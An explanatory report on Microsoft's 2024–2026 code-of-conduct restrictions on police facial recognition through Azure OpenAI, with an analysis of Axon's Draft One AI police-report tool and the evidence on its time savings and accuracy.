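# Microsoft's May 2024 ban on US police use of Azure OpenAI for facial recognition

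## What Microsoft changed in May 2024 and the commitments behind it

Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service gives approved businesses and public bodies cloud access to OpenAI's models, including GPT-4. In early May 2024 Microsoft added two restrictions on police to the service's code of conduct, the contractual list of what customers must and must not do with those models. The US police clause bars facial recognition by or for police departments in the United States. The mobile-camera clause bars law enforcement in any country from using real-time facial recognition on mobile cameras in uncontrolled settings, such as body cameras worn on patrol. Facial recognition here means using software to establish or confirm a person's identity from an image of their face.

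The article *Microsoft further limits law enforcement use of its facial recognition*, from the trade outlet Biometric Update, dated the new text of the code to Wednesday, 1 May, but a Microsoft spokesperson told the business news site PYMNTS that the company had updated it on Thursday, 2 May.

Both clauses were consistent with Microsoft's earlier positions. The company had turned down a police contract of this kind years earlier, had publicly promised in 2020 not to sell facial recognition technology to American police, and already had a rule in the code of conduct against identifying people by their faces.

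### What a code of conduct does

Customers of the service don't get a copy of GPT-4. They write applications that send text or images to a model running on Microsoft's computers and receive the model's output. Microsoft calls these applications integrations, and the May 2024 clauses apply to them. The US police clause covers use "by or for" police departments because, when a department buys software from a vendor, the vendor has the contract with Microsoft. A rule that covered only departments with their own Azure accounts would miss those cases.

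Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service* restricts the models to enterprise customers and partners that have applied for access and that Microsoft has approved. A customer breaches the code if it goes beyond the use it described in its application. Microsoft calls this system of registration and approval Limited Access. The code applies in addition to the Acceptable Use Policy in Microsoft's general terms for online services.

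The main sanction is loss of the service. In the 2025 code that replaced the May 2024 one, Microsoft reserves the right to cut off, at its sole discretion, customers it judges to have broken the rules, and requires everyone to follow the current version. Microsoft can therefore tighten or drop a clause without asking a court or legislature. Such a code gives very little direct help to someone whom police misidentify. The May 2024 code offers a portal for reporting abuse, and Microsoft decides what happens after a report.

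### Two kinds of face matching

Facial recognition covers two operations, which both appear in *What is the Azure Face service?*, Microsoft's documentation for its dedicated face-matching product. Identification compares one face with many stored faces to find out who the person is. Verification compares one face with one stored face to confirm a claimed identity. A door that opens for anyone on a list of enrolled staff uses identification, because the software has to search the whole list. A banking app that asks a new customer for a selfie and a picture of a photo ID uses verification, because it only has to check whether the two pictures show the same person.

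The difference matters for policing because errors in identification grow with the size of the list. A single group in the Face service can hold up to a million people. Even if each comparison had only a one-in-a-million chance of a false match, one search through a full group would turn up one wrong person on average. An officer runs this kind of search when scanning a stranger's face against a watch list of wanted or flagged people.

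The terms of use for OpenAI's models mention faces, although the models are not face-matching products. By May 2024 the service included GPT-4 Turbo with Vision, which takes images along with text and answers questions about them. A user could give it a frame of video and ask who the man on the left is, or give it two photographs and ask whether they show the same person. A developer could also build an application that supplies stored photographs for comparison. A general-purpose model might not do this well, and there is an obvious danger that it would state a wrong name as fact. But these requests don't require a special product, so a rule that covered only products sold as facial recognition would not apply to them.

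### The contract Microsoft refused

Microsoft's position on police use of facial recognition goes back to a request from a California law enforcement agency that wanted the technology in its officers' cars and body cameras. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, described the request at a Stanford conference in April 2019 without naming the agency. He said the officers wanted to scan the face of anyone they pulled over and check it against a database of suspects (Claims Journal, 2019). Microsoft concluded that police would hold innocent women and minorities for questioning more often than other people, because the software was trained mostly on pictures of white men.

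Microsoft's written account of the refusal, in its May 2023 policy report *Governing AI*, has a different emphasis. It presents the refusal as an example of the Sensitive Uses program, an internal review of high-risk projects. The reviewers found the department's plan "premature". The report mentions the technical difficulty of recognising faces in an uncontrolled environment, and adds that the review helped persuade Microsoft that the technology needed a public debate and laws. This passage does not repeat Smith's point about women and minorities. The two accounts are compatible, but "premature" is milder than Smith's reasons would suggest, and it leaves open the possibility of approving such a plan later.

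The refusal probably dates from 2018. *The building blocks of Microsoft's responsible AI program* (2021), written in Microsoft's voice on Adobe's blog, presents it as a red line and links it to Microsoft's 2018 call for governments to regulate facial recognition.

Microsoft was still accepting some public customers at the time. According to Claims Journal, Smith told the same audience that the company had also declined to put facial recognition on cameras across the capital of a country that Freedom House, a nonprofit that rates political liberty, classed as not free. But it had agreed to supply an American prison, reasoning that the setting was limited and the technology would make the institution safer. In December 2018 it had not ruled out sales to police. Microsoft seems to have decided these cases by how many people the cameras would capture and how a wrong match would affect them.

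With the mobile-camera clause of 2024, Microsoft turned its objection to one deal, the California request, into a rule for police everywhere. The clause matches the request in almost every detail. Both mention officers on patrol, body-worn and dash-mounted cameras, and a database of suspects.

### The 2020 pledge and its condition

On 11 June 2020, during the protests over a Minneapolis police officer's killing of George Floyd, Smith went further and said Microsoft would not sell facial recognition to US police departments until a national law "grounded in human rights" governed it. The Los Angeles Times, in *Microsoft says it won't sell facial recognition software to police without new regulations* (2020), also reported that Smith said Microsoft was not supplying any US police department at the time, so the promise ended no existing sales. IBM had said earlier that week that it was leaving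 the facial recognition market, and Amazon had announced a one-year pause on police use of its software.

Smith wanted the pledge to push Congress to pass a law good enough for Microsoft to begin selling facial recognition to police. He argued that if every responsible company left the market, police would buy from less scrupulous ones. Civil liberties groups wanted a different law. *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police from using its facial-recognition technology* (Vanian, 2020) quoted Matt Cagle, an attorney at the American Civil Liberties Union, who wanted legislatures to stop police use altogether. Cagle also called on Microsoft to end its support for state bills that, in his view, would legitimise and expand police use.

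Microsoft then wrote the pledge into its contracts. The Azure licensing terms prohibit the use of Microsoft's facial recognition services by or for a US police department, and a violation may lead to immediate suspension. Anyone who sets up the Face service must also agree to this restriction in the Azure portal.

Smith's condition still appears to be unmet. In May 2026 the documentation for the Face service described the 2020 pledge as a restriction in force, and the ban was still in the Azure licensing terms in September 2026. This is evidence about Microsoft's judgement and only indirectly about Congress, since the company could keep its ban after a law that it thought too weak. The documentation also states the condition more loosely than Smith did, referring to "strong regulation" without requiring a national law. Some rules already exist below the national level. Duffy and Fendorf (2024),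 in *Cyber Week in Review*, a digest from the Council on Foreign Relations, counted more than twenty US jurisdictions that had barred their police from using facial recognition.

### The 2022 limits on the Face API

The pledge covered only American police, but two years later Microsoft put limits on all other customers. From 21 June 2022, new customers had to apply before they could use the facial recognition functions of the Face API (the programming interface to Microsoft's Face service) and two related products. Existing customers would lose access unless Microsoft approved their particular use by 30 June 2023. Face detection, which locates a face in a picture without identifying the person, stayed open to all.

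Microsoft also began withdrawing features that guessed a person's emotional state, gender or age from their face. It gave both ethical and scientific reasons for withdrawing emotion detection, saying that researchers do not agree on what an emotion is and that the link between expression and feeling does not hold reliably across regions and groups. It kept these features for some accessibility software, such as its Seeing AI app.

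US police departments had no way to apply for access to Microsoft's Face API. In its access rules, Microsoft describes use by or for these departments as "strictly prohibited" since the announcement of June 2020. Other customers must choose from a list of accepted uses, and Microsoft may ask them to confirm their use again later.

All these rules applied to products that Microsoft sold for analysing faces and video. The Azure OpenAI Service had its own code of conduct, and in May 2024 Microsoft changed its language on police use to match those rules. Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure AI Vision Face API* contains a mobile-camera clause in nearly the same words as the Azure OpenAI code. The Face API code is undated, so the wording alone does not show which product had the clause first.

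### Why "reaffirmed" is the better word

According to Biometric Update, a version of the Azure OpenAI code from before May 2024 already prohibited anyone, including US police, from using the service to identify or verify people from media containing their faces. The amended code still has a closely matching passage, which names state and local forces and has its own heading about facial recognition by US police. The match suggests that the outlet read the older version correctly. If it did, a detective who asked GPT-4 Turbo with Vision to name a suspect from a photograph was breaking the rules in April 2024 as well as in May.

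HotHardware wrote in *Microsoft Roadblocks Police Use Of Its AI Tool For Facial Recognition* that the new language "reaffirms" the ban, and Biometric Update used the verb "clarify". Both verbs fit the evidence better than any report of a new prohibition. Microsoft took a point already contained in a broader passage and gave it its own line in the list of prohibitions for integrations. It also spelled out the patrol-camera case for police worldwide, though how much either clause adds in practice depends on the exceptions to the general ban.

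The US police clause applies only to facial recognition, so it does not cover a department that uses the same models to summarise a policy manual. Some of the first coverage got this scope wrong, as well as the clause's novelty. On 3 May the technology site Fudzilla, in *Microsoft orders cops to stop using its AI* (2024), reported that Microsoft had banned American police from using the service's generative AI and that the terms ruled out all US police work.

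The change was easy to mistake for a total ban that week because Axon, the company that makes Tasers and body cameras, had just announced Draft One, which uses GPT-4 to turn body-camera audio into draft police reports. A total ban would have looked like Microsoft's response. By 5 May, the New Zealand broadcaster RNZ had reported the scope correctly in *Microsoft bans US police using AI for facial recognition on cloud service* (2024). It also explained why the mobile-camera clause might matter in New Zealand, where police were still debating whether to wear body cameras and public agencies regularly use Microsoft's cloud. John Bambenek, a consultant quoted by PYMNTS, made a different mistake when he said that the ban "applies to law enforcement everywhere". That is true of the mobile-camera clause, but the other clause applies only to US police departments.

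## How the prohibitions are worded and how they have changed

In the May 2024 code, Microsoft put the two police clauses at the end of a long list of things that integrations must not do. The items overlap, and an integration breaks the code if any one of them covers it, so the police clauses make sense only alongside the bans that apply to all customers.

### The US police clause

Microsoft forbids any use of an integration "for facial recognition purposes" by or for a US police department. The code does not define these terms, and each of them affects how much the clause prohibits.

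The words "by or for" come from Microsoft's older restriction on its dedicated face products. According to Microsoft's *Transparency note* for the Face service, a customer may not use facial recognition if it is a US police department or is "allowing use of such services by or for" one. In the Azure OpenAI code of conduct, the same words would cover departments, their software vendors, and any contractor that runs the searches itself and sends a department the results.

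The phrase "facial recognition purposes" makes the clause depend on what the customer is doing, regardless of the product's name. A content rule later in the May code, under a heading about US police, describes the forbidden act as "identification or verification of individual identities" from media that show faces. The ban therefore covers checking a suspect's photo against a single mugshot as well as searching a whole gallery. It doesn't cover counting the faces in a crowd, because the software doesn't identify anyone. Guessing from a face that someone is angry isn't covered by this clause either, but another line forbids it for every customer.

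The phrase "for facial recognition purposes" may have been a late addition. The AI Report newsletter's *Microsoft bans police from using facial recognition AI* reported that Microsoft's earlier language lacked it. Without the phrase, the rule would have barred US police from the service altogether. Microsoft's code for the Face API had a similar rule, which barred any use "by or for a police department in the United States". One newsletter is weak evidence, and Biometric Update instead described the older Azure OpenAI rule as a ban on identifying people. But if a version without the phrase was online even briefly, it would explain why Fudzilla reported on 3 May that the ban was total.

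The third term, "a police department in the United States", clearly covers a city force, but it is less clear whether it covers a sheriff's office or a federal agency such as the FBI. Microsoft used the wider term "any law enforcement" in the mobile-camera clause, which suggests that it meant something narrower here. The content rule mentions only "state or local police". The PYMNTS article *Microsoft's Facial Recognition Ban Points to Growing Qualms Over Privacy* paraphrased the clause more broadly than its text, as covering law enforcement agencies in the United States. An agency outside the clause would still have to obey the general identification ban.

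### The mobile-camera clause

The second clause applies worldwide but to a much more specific activity. Five conditions must all hold:

1. The facial recognition happens in real time. The code sets no time limit, but the neighbouring ban on tracking people covers "near real-time" identification as well, and this clause does not.
2. The camera is mobile. Microsoft's examples are body-worn and dash-mounted cameras. A camera fixed to a lamp post would not count.
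3. The user is a law enforcement body, in any country. This is wider than "police department" and would include a sheriff's office or the FBI.
4. The user is attempting to identify someone. A search that finds no match still counts. Verification goes unmentioned.
5. The setting is uncontrolled, or "in the wild". A street qualifies. A booking room, where the light is steady and the person faces the camera, presumably does not.

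Microsoft then gives the example of officers on patrol using body-worn or dash-mounted cameras to look for people in a database of suspects or former inmates. The phrase "without limitation" precedes the example, which is standard contract language meaning that the example does not narrow the rule. If the five conditions held, the clause would also cover a live search for missing children and, most likely, a search using a phone in an officer's hand.

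The clause makes the mobile camera a condition of the ban and mentions the database only as part of an example. Quartz instead presented mobile cameras as one example of forbidden real-time recognition, and the database search as an alternative to the uncontrolled setting. On that reading, Microsoft had banned any live police search of a suspect database, including searches through fixed cameras, which is far more than the clause covers.

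Microsoft originally wrote this clause for its dedicated face products, not for language models. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Expands on AI Face Standardization Rules and Guidelines* quoted almost the same sentence from the company's facial recognition policy in June 2022, nearly two years before the wording entered the Azure OpenAI code of conduct.

That origin helps to explain why the clause is so narrow. The 2022 policy permitted some public-sector uses, including humanitarian assistance and, in court cases, scans of suspects police had already apprehended. Police outside the United States could get approval for some kinds of facial recognition, so it made sense to prohibit patrol scanning specifically. The Azure OpenAI code of May 2024 listed no approved police uses of facial recognition, so the clause was less necessary there.

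### The bans that apply to every customer

The general identification ban appears twice in the May 2024 list. One line forbids all customers to identify or verify people by their faces or other physical or behavioural characteristics, except for media, entertainment and accessibility uses that the Limited Access form permits. The exception might cover a broadcaster labelling the actors in its film archive, or an app that tells a blind user who is in a photograph.

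The next line forbids nearly the same thing, "based on media containing people's faces", and has no exception. The content rule, which applies to "any user", has no exception either. Read literally, the second line leaves the exception almost nothing to cover, because a model can only receive a face through an image or a video. This looks more like careless drafting than a decision to withdraw the exception, since Microsoft's next version merged the two lines and kept an exception.

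Microsoft also bans tracking people without their valid consent. The ban covers ongoing surveillance, persistent tracking, and real-time or near real-time identification, and it applies to any personal information, not only faces. An officer on patrol can hardly get consent from everyone who walks past.

These two bans already ruled out most of what the police clauses rule out. If an officer in Ohio had used GPT-4 Turbo with Vision in May 2024 to identify strangers from a body camera, the scan would have broken the general ban and the tracking ban as well as both police clauses. TechRadar's *Microsoft doesn't want police forces using Azure AI for facial recognition* described the amendment as extending limits on US state and local police to agencies around the world. But if Biometric Update was right that the older rule covered every user, it already applied to police abroad.

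The amendment added a prohibition without exceptions. Microsoft can approve uses that the general ban would otherwise forbid, and consent lifts the tracking ban, but neither lifts the police clauses. This added little in May 2024, because nobody could plausibly register a search for suspects as an entertainment use. It might have mattered if a company with approval to label faces in television footage had then sold the same tool to a police department.

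The difference grows over time because the exceptions to the general ban depended on a form. According to Microsoft's *Limited access to Azure OpenAI Service*, customers chose their uses from a list that varied with the models they wanted, and they needed another form to add a use later. Microsoft could therefore allow more kinds of identification by changing its form, without editing the code of conduct. To allow facial recognition by American police, it would have to change a published clause, and journalists and civil liberties groups could see the change.

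### Three versions of the text

Microsoft did not number or date the 2024 versions of the code. Archived copies show only when someone saved the page, and here those dates are misleading. A copy from July 2024 has the phrase "a state or local police department", while one from November 2024 has "a police department". The dates alone would suggest that Microsoft broadened the clause in the autumn.

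Press quotations from May 2024 show that the November copy contains the older text. Techstrong.ai's *Microsoft: U.S. Police Can't Use Azure OpenAI for Facial Recognition* (2024) quoted the clause with "a police department", and also quoted a ban on inferring sensitive attributes "from images or videos of them". Both phrases are in the November copy but not the July one. Quartz reproduced a grammatical slip, "to attempt to identify individual", which Microsoft corrected in the July copy. The 2025 code keeps that correction and the words "state or local". The November copy most likely came from a page or cache that still held the old text.

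| Version | US police clause applies to | Exceptions to the general identification ban | Services under the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | "a police department" | Approved media, entertainment and accessibility uses | Azure OpenAI Service |
| Mid-2024 | "a state or local police department" | Any use permitted in the Limited Access form | Azure OpenAI Service; the content rules also cover Microsoft's other generative AI services |
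| 2025 (1.0 in February, 2.0 in April) | "a state or local police department", with identification and verification spelled out | Customers approved for modified content filtering or abuse monitoring | Microsoft's AI services generally, including the Face API |

The mobile-camera clause stayed the same throughout, apart from the corrected slip.

In the mid-2024 text, Microsoft changed the US police clause to refer to state and local police, as the content rule already did. This makes it fairly clear that the clause doesn't cover federal agencies. Microsoft also widened the exception to the general ban from a few named fields to any use listed on the form. That made the police clauses more important, since the form could now in principle include any purpose.

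The same version added an exception for safety work that applies to the whole code. Customers may handle otherwise forbidden content to build safety systems or to test Microsoft's generative AI, and may use any harmful results only for evaluation and reporting. On its face, the exception covers the police clauses too, but it does not allow a department to use the service to find a suspect.

### The 2025 consolidation

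In 2025 Microsoft merged its codes for generative AI, the Face API and synthetic speech into a single Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct. Version 1.0 is dated 26 February and version 2.0 is dated 1 April. Version 2.0 added rules for autonomous systems, and its usage restrictions explicitly cover applications that act without a person directing each step. The police clauses therefore still apply to a vendor whose AI agent decides when to run a face search.

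The US police clause now explicitly covers identification and verification, and the separate content rule about US police is gone. The ban is the same for customers of the OpenAI models, but more clearly worded. The wording is narrower for Face API customers, because the old Face code barred US police departments from any use of the product. The change probably allowed little new use in practice, because Microsoft's separate ban in the Azure licensing terms still applies.

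The new exception to the general ban covers customers whom Microsoft has approved for "modified content filtering and/or abuse monitoring". Content filters screen a model's prompts and outputs. Abuse monitoring looks for recurring content or behaviour that suggests a customer may be breaking the code, according to Microsoft's *Abuse monitoring*. Microsoft normally stores prompts and outputs temporarily for this purpose, and its staff may review what the automated system flags. Customers approved for modified monitoring are exempt from this storage and review.

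The customers allowed to identify people by their faces can therefore include some that Microsoft monitors less closely. But in mid-2024, Microsoft offered these modifications only to customers who worked with a Microsoft account team and accepted further limits on use. Unlike the May 2024 exception, the current one doesn't mention a particular purpose, so someone reading the code can't tell which kinds of identification Microsoft has approved.

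The exception also fits the Face API badly. A bank already needs Microsoft's approval to use the Face API to check a customer's selfie against a photo ID. Yet the general ban, read literally, would forbid the comparison unless the bank also had approval for modified filtering or monitoring. The wording is unclear, but Microsoft presumably treats approval for the Face API as enough, since the code refers separately to the terms for Limited Access services.

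Microsoft said the new structure and phrasing would align better with emerging regulation such as the EU's AI Act. Some neighbouring clauses now contain exceptions for law enforcement. The ban on using biometric data to sort people by traits such as race exempts categorising such data "in the area of law enforcement". Police may also infer sensitive information about people without their consent if the use is lawful and a fair and independent judiciary oversees it, an exception Microsoft carried over from the Face API code. Microsoft added a ban on building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping faces from the internet or CCTV.

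Microsoft clearly considered exceptions for police when it drafted this version but included none in the two clauses on police facial recognition, which is fairly good evidence that it meant those clauses to be absolute.

### Models from other companies

Version 2.0 is the latest known version of the code. Microsoft made the relevant changes in 2026 in its Product Terms, the company's general licensing conditions, and they concerned which models the code covers. The Azure OpenAI Service is now part of Microsoft Foundry, a platform that also offers models from other companies. Microsoft sells some of these itself, on its own terms, and classifies others as "Non-Microsoft Products", which customers use under their makers' licences.

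Microsoft's *Summary of Changes* entry for 1 June 2026 described customers' use of these non-Microsoft models as "still subject to" the code, which implies that nothing had changed. According to *Microsoft Product Terms Update* (2026), by the licensing consultancy SAMexpert, however, the code had until June applied only to Microsoft's own AI services and the models that Microsoft sold directly. In its July edition, SAMexpert compared successive versions of the terms and found that Microsoft had added a provision on 1 July, unannounced, that counts third-party models in Foundry as Microsoft AI services for the purposes of the code.

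SAMexpert's account is more convincing because the consultancy compared the contract texts. It also found that Microsoft had added three prohibitions to its Acceptable Use Policy in June and described the change as an update "for clarity".

This closed a possible loophole in the police clauses. Before July 2026, a vendor that wanted to match faces for a police department could have chosen another company's vision model from the Foundry catalogue and argued that the code did not apply. That argument no longer works in Foundry, though it might still work elsewhere on Azure. Microsoft also classifies third-party models in Azure Databricks, a data analysis service, as non-Microsoft products, but its terms for that service include no equivalent sentence about the code.

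No entry in Microsoft's change log from November 2025 to November 2026 mentions police or facial recognition. This is only weak evidence that the clauses are unchanged, because the code is a separate document that Microsoft can revise without changing the Product Terms.

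## Axon's Draft One and why the ban does not stop it

Neither police clause covers Draft One, because the software does not analyse faces. It gives GPT-4 a transcript of body-camera audio, and GPT-4 drafts the narrative, the part of a police report in which the officer describes what happened.

### From recording to signed report

At the launch on 23 April, Axon (2024) promised a draft within five minutes of the end of an incident. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) sets out the steps:

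1. The officer stops recording. The camera uploads the audio, and Axon's software transcribes it.
2. The officer picks one or more recordings, enters the type of incident, the severity of any charge and whether there was an arrest, and chooses a length. The officer can also speak or type extra details.
3. The model writes a narrative from the transcript and these details. Where information is missing, it leaves a placeholder in brackets.
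4. The officer corrects the draft, deals with the placeholders and adds anything that nobody said aloud.
5. The officer types their name under a statement that they used Draft One, reviewed the text and would testify to its accuracy. They then paste the narrative into the department's records system or submit it to a supervisor.

Axon's study *Comparing quality between Officer-only and Draft One report narratives* includes a sample draft about a traffic stop in a school zone. The draft has placeholders for how the officer measured the driver's speed and why the driver got a warning instead of a citation. It calls the driver Mike, the name on his licence. Draft One had no picture of the licence or the driver, so the officer presumably said the name aloud.

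The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, investigated Draft One in 2025 and found that it does not process the video. Axon's guide describes two features consistent with that finding. A department can let staff use Draft One without letting them watch the footage, since the transcript is enough. If the department allows it, an officer can also dictate what happened instead of using the recording.

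Noah Spitzer-Williams, who manages Draft One at Axon, told ASIS International, an association of security professionals, that audio usually captures more of the story. In a typical minor case, the crime is over when the officer arrives, and the officer's work is talking to victims and witnesses.

Draft One is therefore outside both clauses. The US police clause applies only to use for "facial recognition purposes", which Draft One does not have, and the mobile-camera clause applies only to searching for people in real time, which it does not do. Using a body camera does not change either result.

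### The clauses that do apply

Other parts of Microsoft's code do cover Draft One, including the rule that limits customers to the use they declared. Axon's declaration is not public, but if it described drafting reports from audio, Axon would need a new approval to add face matching. The police clauses would forbid that feature for US departments anyway. Axon has since tested facial recognition separately in Edmonton, Canada. The code also bans guessing emotions, including from speech patterns, so Axon could not have the model note that a witness sounded frightened.

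The clause on human oversight matters most. Microsoft forbids integrations from making decisions "without appropriate human oversight" if they may seriously affect a person's legal position. A police report can have that effect because prosecutors use it to decide on charges. The code separately requires "meaningful human oversight" where appropriate. That requirement should apply to a document that may send someone to jail, even though Axon could argue that Draft One only writes text and decides nothing.

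Axon relies on the officer's review to meet this need, and departments choose how strictly to enforce it through two optional checks. One requires officers to change between 10% and 40% of the words. The other inserts absurd sentences, such as one about a spy network of trained squirrels, which the officer must delete before submitting the report. An officer working in Axon's evidence system can also copy up to half of a draft in short pieces before the software asks for a signature.

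By default, Axon turns Draft One off for felonies and for any incident with an arrest, where an error would do the most harm. A department can lift those limits. The limits also depend on the incident details the officer enters, so a blocked officer could change those details and try again, although the audit trail would record the change.

In its 2025 code, Microsoft added a duty to disclose AI-generated output so that users are not deceived about its origin or able to deceive others. An officer using Draft One knows that AI drafted the report, but a defence lawyer reading the finished version may not, because departments decide whether to add a notice and officers can delete it. Whether this breaches the code is debatable, because by then the officer has adopted the words as their own.

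### Did Draft One prompt the amendment?

Microsoft changed the code eight or nine days after Axon launched Draft One. The timing made a connection look likely, but Microsoft declined to tell The Register why it had revised the policy, TechRadar reported. Journalists also did not know whether the code applied to Draft One, because OpenAI sells access to its models directly. The Ukrainian site Mezha.Media (2024), citing TechCrunch, said it was unclear whether Axon was using GPT-4 through Azure.

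Microsoft's customer story *Axon enhances public safety and cuts report-writing time in half* (October 2024) describes how Axon built a prototype of Draft One on Azure OpenAI Service in early 2023 and then worked with Microsoft to speed up development. The story also puts the April 2024 release less than a year after the project began, which doesn't fit a prototype from early 2023, but on either date Microsoft knew about Draft One long before the public did.

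Five months after the amendment, Microsoft was advertising Draft One as a success for its cloud. This is strong evidence that Microsoft did not mean to stop the product, but it does not show why Microsoft changed the code of conduct.

The best argument that the ban is linked to Draft One is that Draft One paired an OpenAI model with body cameras, and a product that names the people on camera is an obvious next step. A company worried about that step would write clauses very like these, so there could be a connection even though the clauses don't cover Draft One.

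Still, Microsoft hardly needed Draft One as a reason for the ban. The California refusal and the 2022 wording of the mobile-camera clause both predate the product. Microsoft had worked with Axon for about a year, so the launch can't have surprised it. Microsoft also made GPT-4 Turbo with Vision generally available on Azure at about the same time. That model is more directly relevant to facial recognition than a tool that handles transcripts, and its release seems at least as likely to have prompted a review of the code of conduct. Draft One's launch may have affected when Microsoft published the clauses, but there is no sign that it affected what they prohibit.

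### Does it save time?

Axon sells Draft One mainly as a way to cut paperwork. The best-known figure for the product, an 82% decrease in time spent writing reports, came from Robert Younger, a police sergeant in Fort Collins, Colorado, whose department was testing it. Axon also claimed that trials at several agencies had saved roughly an hour a day. Microsoft's customer story first gives 82% as the general result, but Spitzer-Williams later says in it that most officers halve their writing time and that "some agencies" see up to 82%. Neither company explained how the agencies had measured the time saved.

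The first independent test of Draft One found no clear reduction in the time officers spent on reports. Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024), in *No Man's Hand*, randomly assigned 42 patrol officers in Manchester, New Hampshire, to use Draft One and 43 to write reports as usual. They timed 755 reports, from when an officer opened each one to when they submitted it.

In the main analysis, the Draft One group took about 30 minutes less per report, but a few reports had stayed open for so long that this figure means very little. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 107 minutes saved to 48 minutes lost. When the researchers dropped the longest 5% of reports, the Draft One group took about three minutes longer than the other group's average of 47 minutes, a difference well within chance. They also analyzed all the reports on a logarithmic scale, which reduces the influence of extreme values,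 and estimated a saving of 2%, with a margin of roughly 20% either way. A comparison of 6,084 reports over a full year also found no significant effect.

These results are hard to reconcile with Draft One halving the time a report takes, but they do not rule out a saving on the narrative alone. The measured time included entering data on every witness and piece of property, which Draft One does not do. Many officers also already used templates for common incidents, which would have left less time to save. Manchester is also only one mid-sized department, and its officers had just learned the software from a 17-minute video.

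Police in Anchorage, Alaska, had a similar experience. After a three-month trial, their deputy chief said that reviewing drafts had reduced the time officers saved, according to EFF. Both departments dropped Draft One in 2024. The technology blog Techdirt, drawing on reporting by Forbes, added that most Manchester officers still believed the software had made them faster. If so, enthusiastic accounts from other departments are weak evidence of time saved unless those departments checked the timestamps.

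### Are the reports any better?

Axon had 24 outside reviewers rate 118 narratives, half written by officers with Draft One and half without it. The reviewers did not know which were which, and each scored the narratives from 1 to 5 on five qualities. Draft One narratives scored higher on terminology (4.20 against 3.97) and coherence (4.05 against 3.75), and about the same on completeness, neutrality and objectivity.

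The five qualities did not include accuracy, so a narrative could be neutral, complete and well written and still attribute a threat to the wrong person. Axon also took the narratives from departments' files instead of randomly assigning officers to use Draft One, so officers may have used it for the simpler incidents.

In a later study described by the ACLU, which opposes AI-written police reports, 92 senior officers rated reports from a pool of 80 that included 20 drafted with Draft One. The officers could not tell which reports involved AI, and their ratings showed no reliable difference in overall quality. But they rated the AI-assisted reports lower on accuracy, enough to move a typical report from the 50th percentile to about the 36th.

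This is a rating of how accurate the reports seemed, not a count of errors against the recordings. The result was also only moderately strong (p = 0.038). Because the researchers tested five qualities, a strict correction would lower the significance threshold to 0.01, which neither this finding nor Axon's two favourable ones would meet. The evidence on quality is therefore weak on both sides, and a study that compares finished reports with the footage would be more useful than either side's findings.

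Axon said it had turned off the "creativity" of the underlying model, which it named as GPT-4 Turbo, to stop it from speculating, but this does not fix errors in the transcript. The City of Boulder, Colorado, warns of weaker drafts when an incident is chaotic, several people talk at once or an interview runs long. In Heber City, Utah, report-writing software of this kind produced a report saying that an officer had turned into a frog, because *The Princess and the Frog* was playing in the background. Any officer would catch that error, but a misheard "yeah" that reads like a confession is much easier to miss.

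### Unsaved drafts and state law

EFF's main complaint in 2025 was that nobody could check whether officers were catching such errors. Draft One did not keep the model's original text. Once an officer pasted the edited narrative into another system and closed the window, no record remained of whether the officer or the software had written each sentence. An officer accused of a false statement could blame the software. Spitzer-Williams's team had chosen this design. An Axon product manager told a panel that the company wanted to avoid "more disclosure headaches" for its customers and for attorneys' offices.

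Axon replied to its critics that Draft One has safeguards to make its use "visible at every stage". The software logs each request for a draft and each signature. Another Axon manager argued that nobody expects an officer with a word processor to save every version. EFF's answer, which seems right, is that a Draft One report has two authors, unlike a word-processed one, and a court may need to know which of them wrote what. The log shows that an officer used Draft One, but not which parts of the report the software wrote.

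California's SB 524, which became law in October 2025, requires police to disclose when they have used AI to write any part of an official report, and to keep the first draft for as long as the final report. While the bill was pending, EFF pointed out that Draft One, as it then worked, could not comply. Axon then announced an option to retain original drafts, planned for December 2025, citing "new legislation". The option is off by default, so a California department has to turn it on. It saves only the model's first text, without the officer's later edits or the extra details the officer dictated beforehand.

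EFF also pointed to a Utah bill that would require disclosure of AI-generated reports. Prosecutors can act without a new law. The prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, has told police it will not accept any narrative written with the help of AI.

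## What the ban leaves open in the United States and abroad

The two police clauses leave foreign forces more room than American police to use facial recognition on Azure. Some early coverage noted this, including Biometric Update, which wrote that foreign forces "may have more options." But the general identification ban covers every customer, so an agency outside both police clauses still needs Microsoft's approval to identify anyone by their face.

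The table applies the 2025 code, the latest known version, to six cases. The last column shows whether Microsoft could allow each use without rewriting the code, not whether it would.

| Case | Clauses that apply | Could Microsoft approve it? |
|---|---|---|
| A US city force matches a still image against mugshots | US police clause, general identification ban | No |
| A contractor does the same for a US sheriff | General identification ban, probably the US police clause | Probably not |
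| A US federal agency matches a still image against mugshots | General identification ban | Yes |
| A foreign force searches fixed-camera footage days later | General identification ban | Yes |
| A foreign force searches live video from fixed cameras | General identification ban, tracking ban | No, unless the people filmed consent |
| A foreign officer's body camera searches for suspects live | Mobile-camera clause, general identification ban, tracking ban | No |

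### American agencies

Sheriff's offices are the hardest American case. The US police clause covers contractors, but a sheriff's office may not count as "a state or local police department". In much of the country, sheriff's deputies patrol roads and make arrests, which makes their office in effect a local police department. The argument for excluding a sheriff's office is stronger where it mainly runs a county jail, since Microsoft once agreed to supply facial recognition to an American prison. Even then, a sheriff's contractor would need an exception to the general ban.

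A federal agency such as the FBI needs that exception too, but the US police clause does not apply to it. However, the mobile-camera clause does apply to federal agents who search for suspects with live body cameras. And if an FBI analyst runs a search on behalf of a city detective, the search is "for" a local police department, so the US police clause applies. Joint task forces, in which local officers work on federal investigations, are harder to classify.

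The US police clause also covers only faces. A city force that wanted to identify an emergency caller by voice would break the general ban, which includes voices, but Microsoft could approve the search. Searching footage for a man in a red jacket probably breaks no clause, because a jacket is not a physical characteristic and the search does not identify him. If officers then followed him from camera to camera, they could break the ban on persistent tracking, which applies to any personal data.

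### Police in other countries

Suppose a foreign police force obtains video from a railway station's fixed cameras three days after a robbery and compares the robber's face with its mugshots. The mobile-camera clause doesn't apply, because the cameras are fixed and the search isn't live. The tracking ban probably doesn't either, because a single search of old footage is neither near real-time nor persistent. That leaves only the general ban, which Microsoft can lift. Microsoft could conceivably approve the search, since its 2022 policy for its face products let foreign police apply for some uses.

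A live search through the same cameras falls under the tracking ban, which only the consent of the people filmed can lift. A sign at the station entrance would be a weak substitute for consent. On a literal reading, a court order would not lift the ban either. The clause just before it forbids only "unlawful" tracking and surveillance, but Microsoft did not use that word in the tracking ban.

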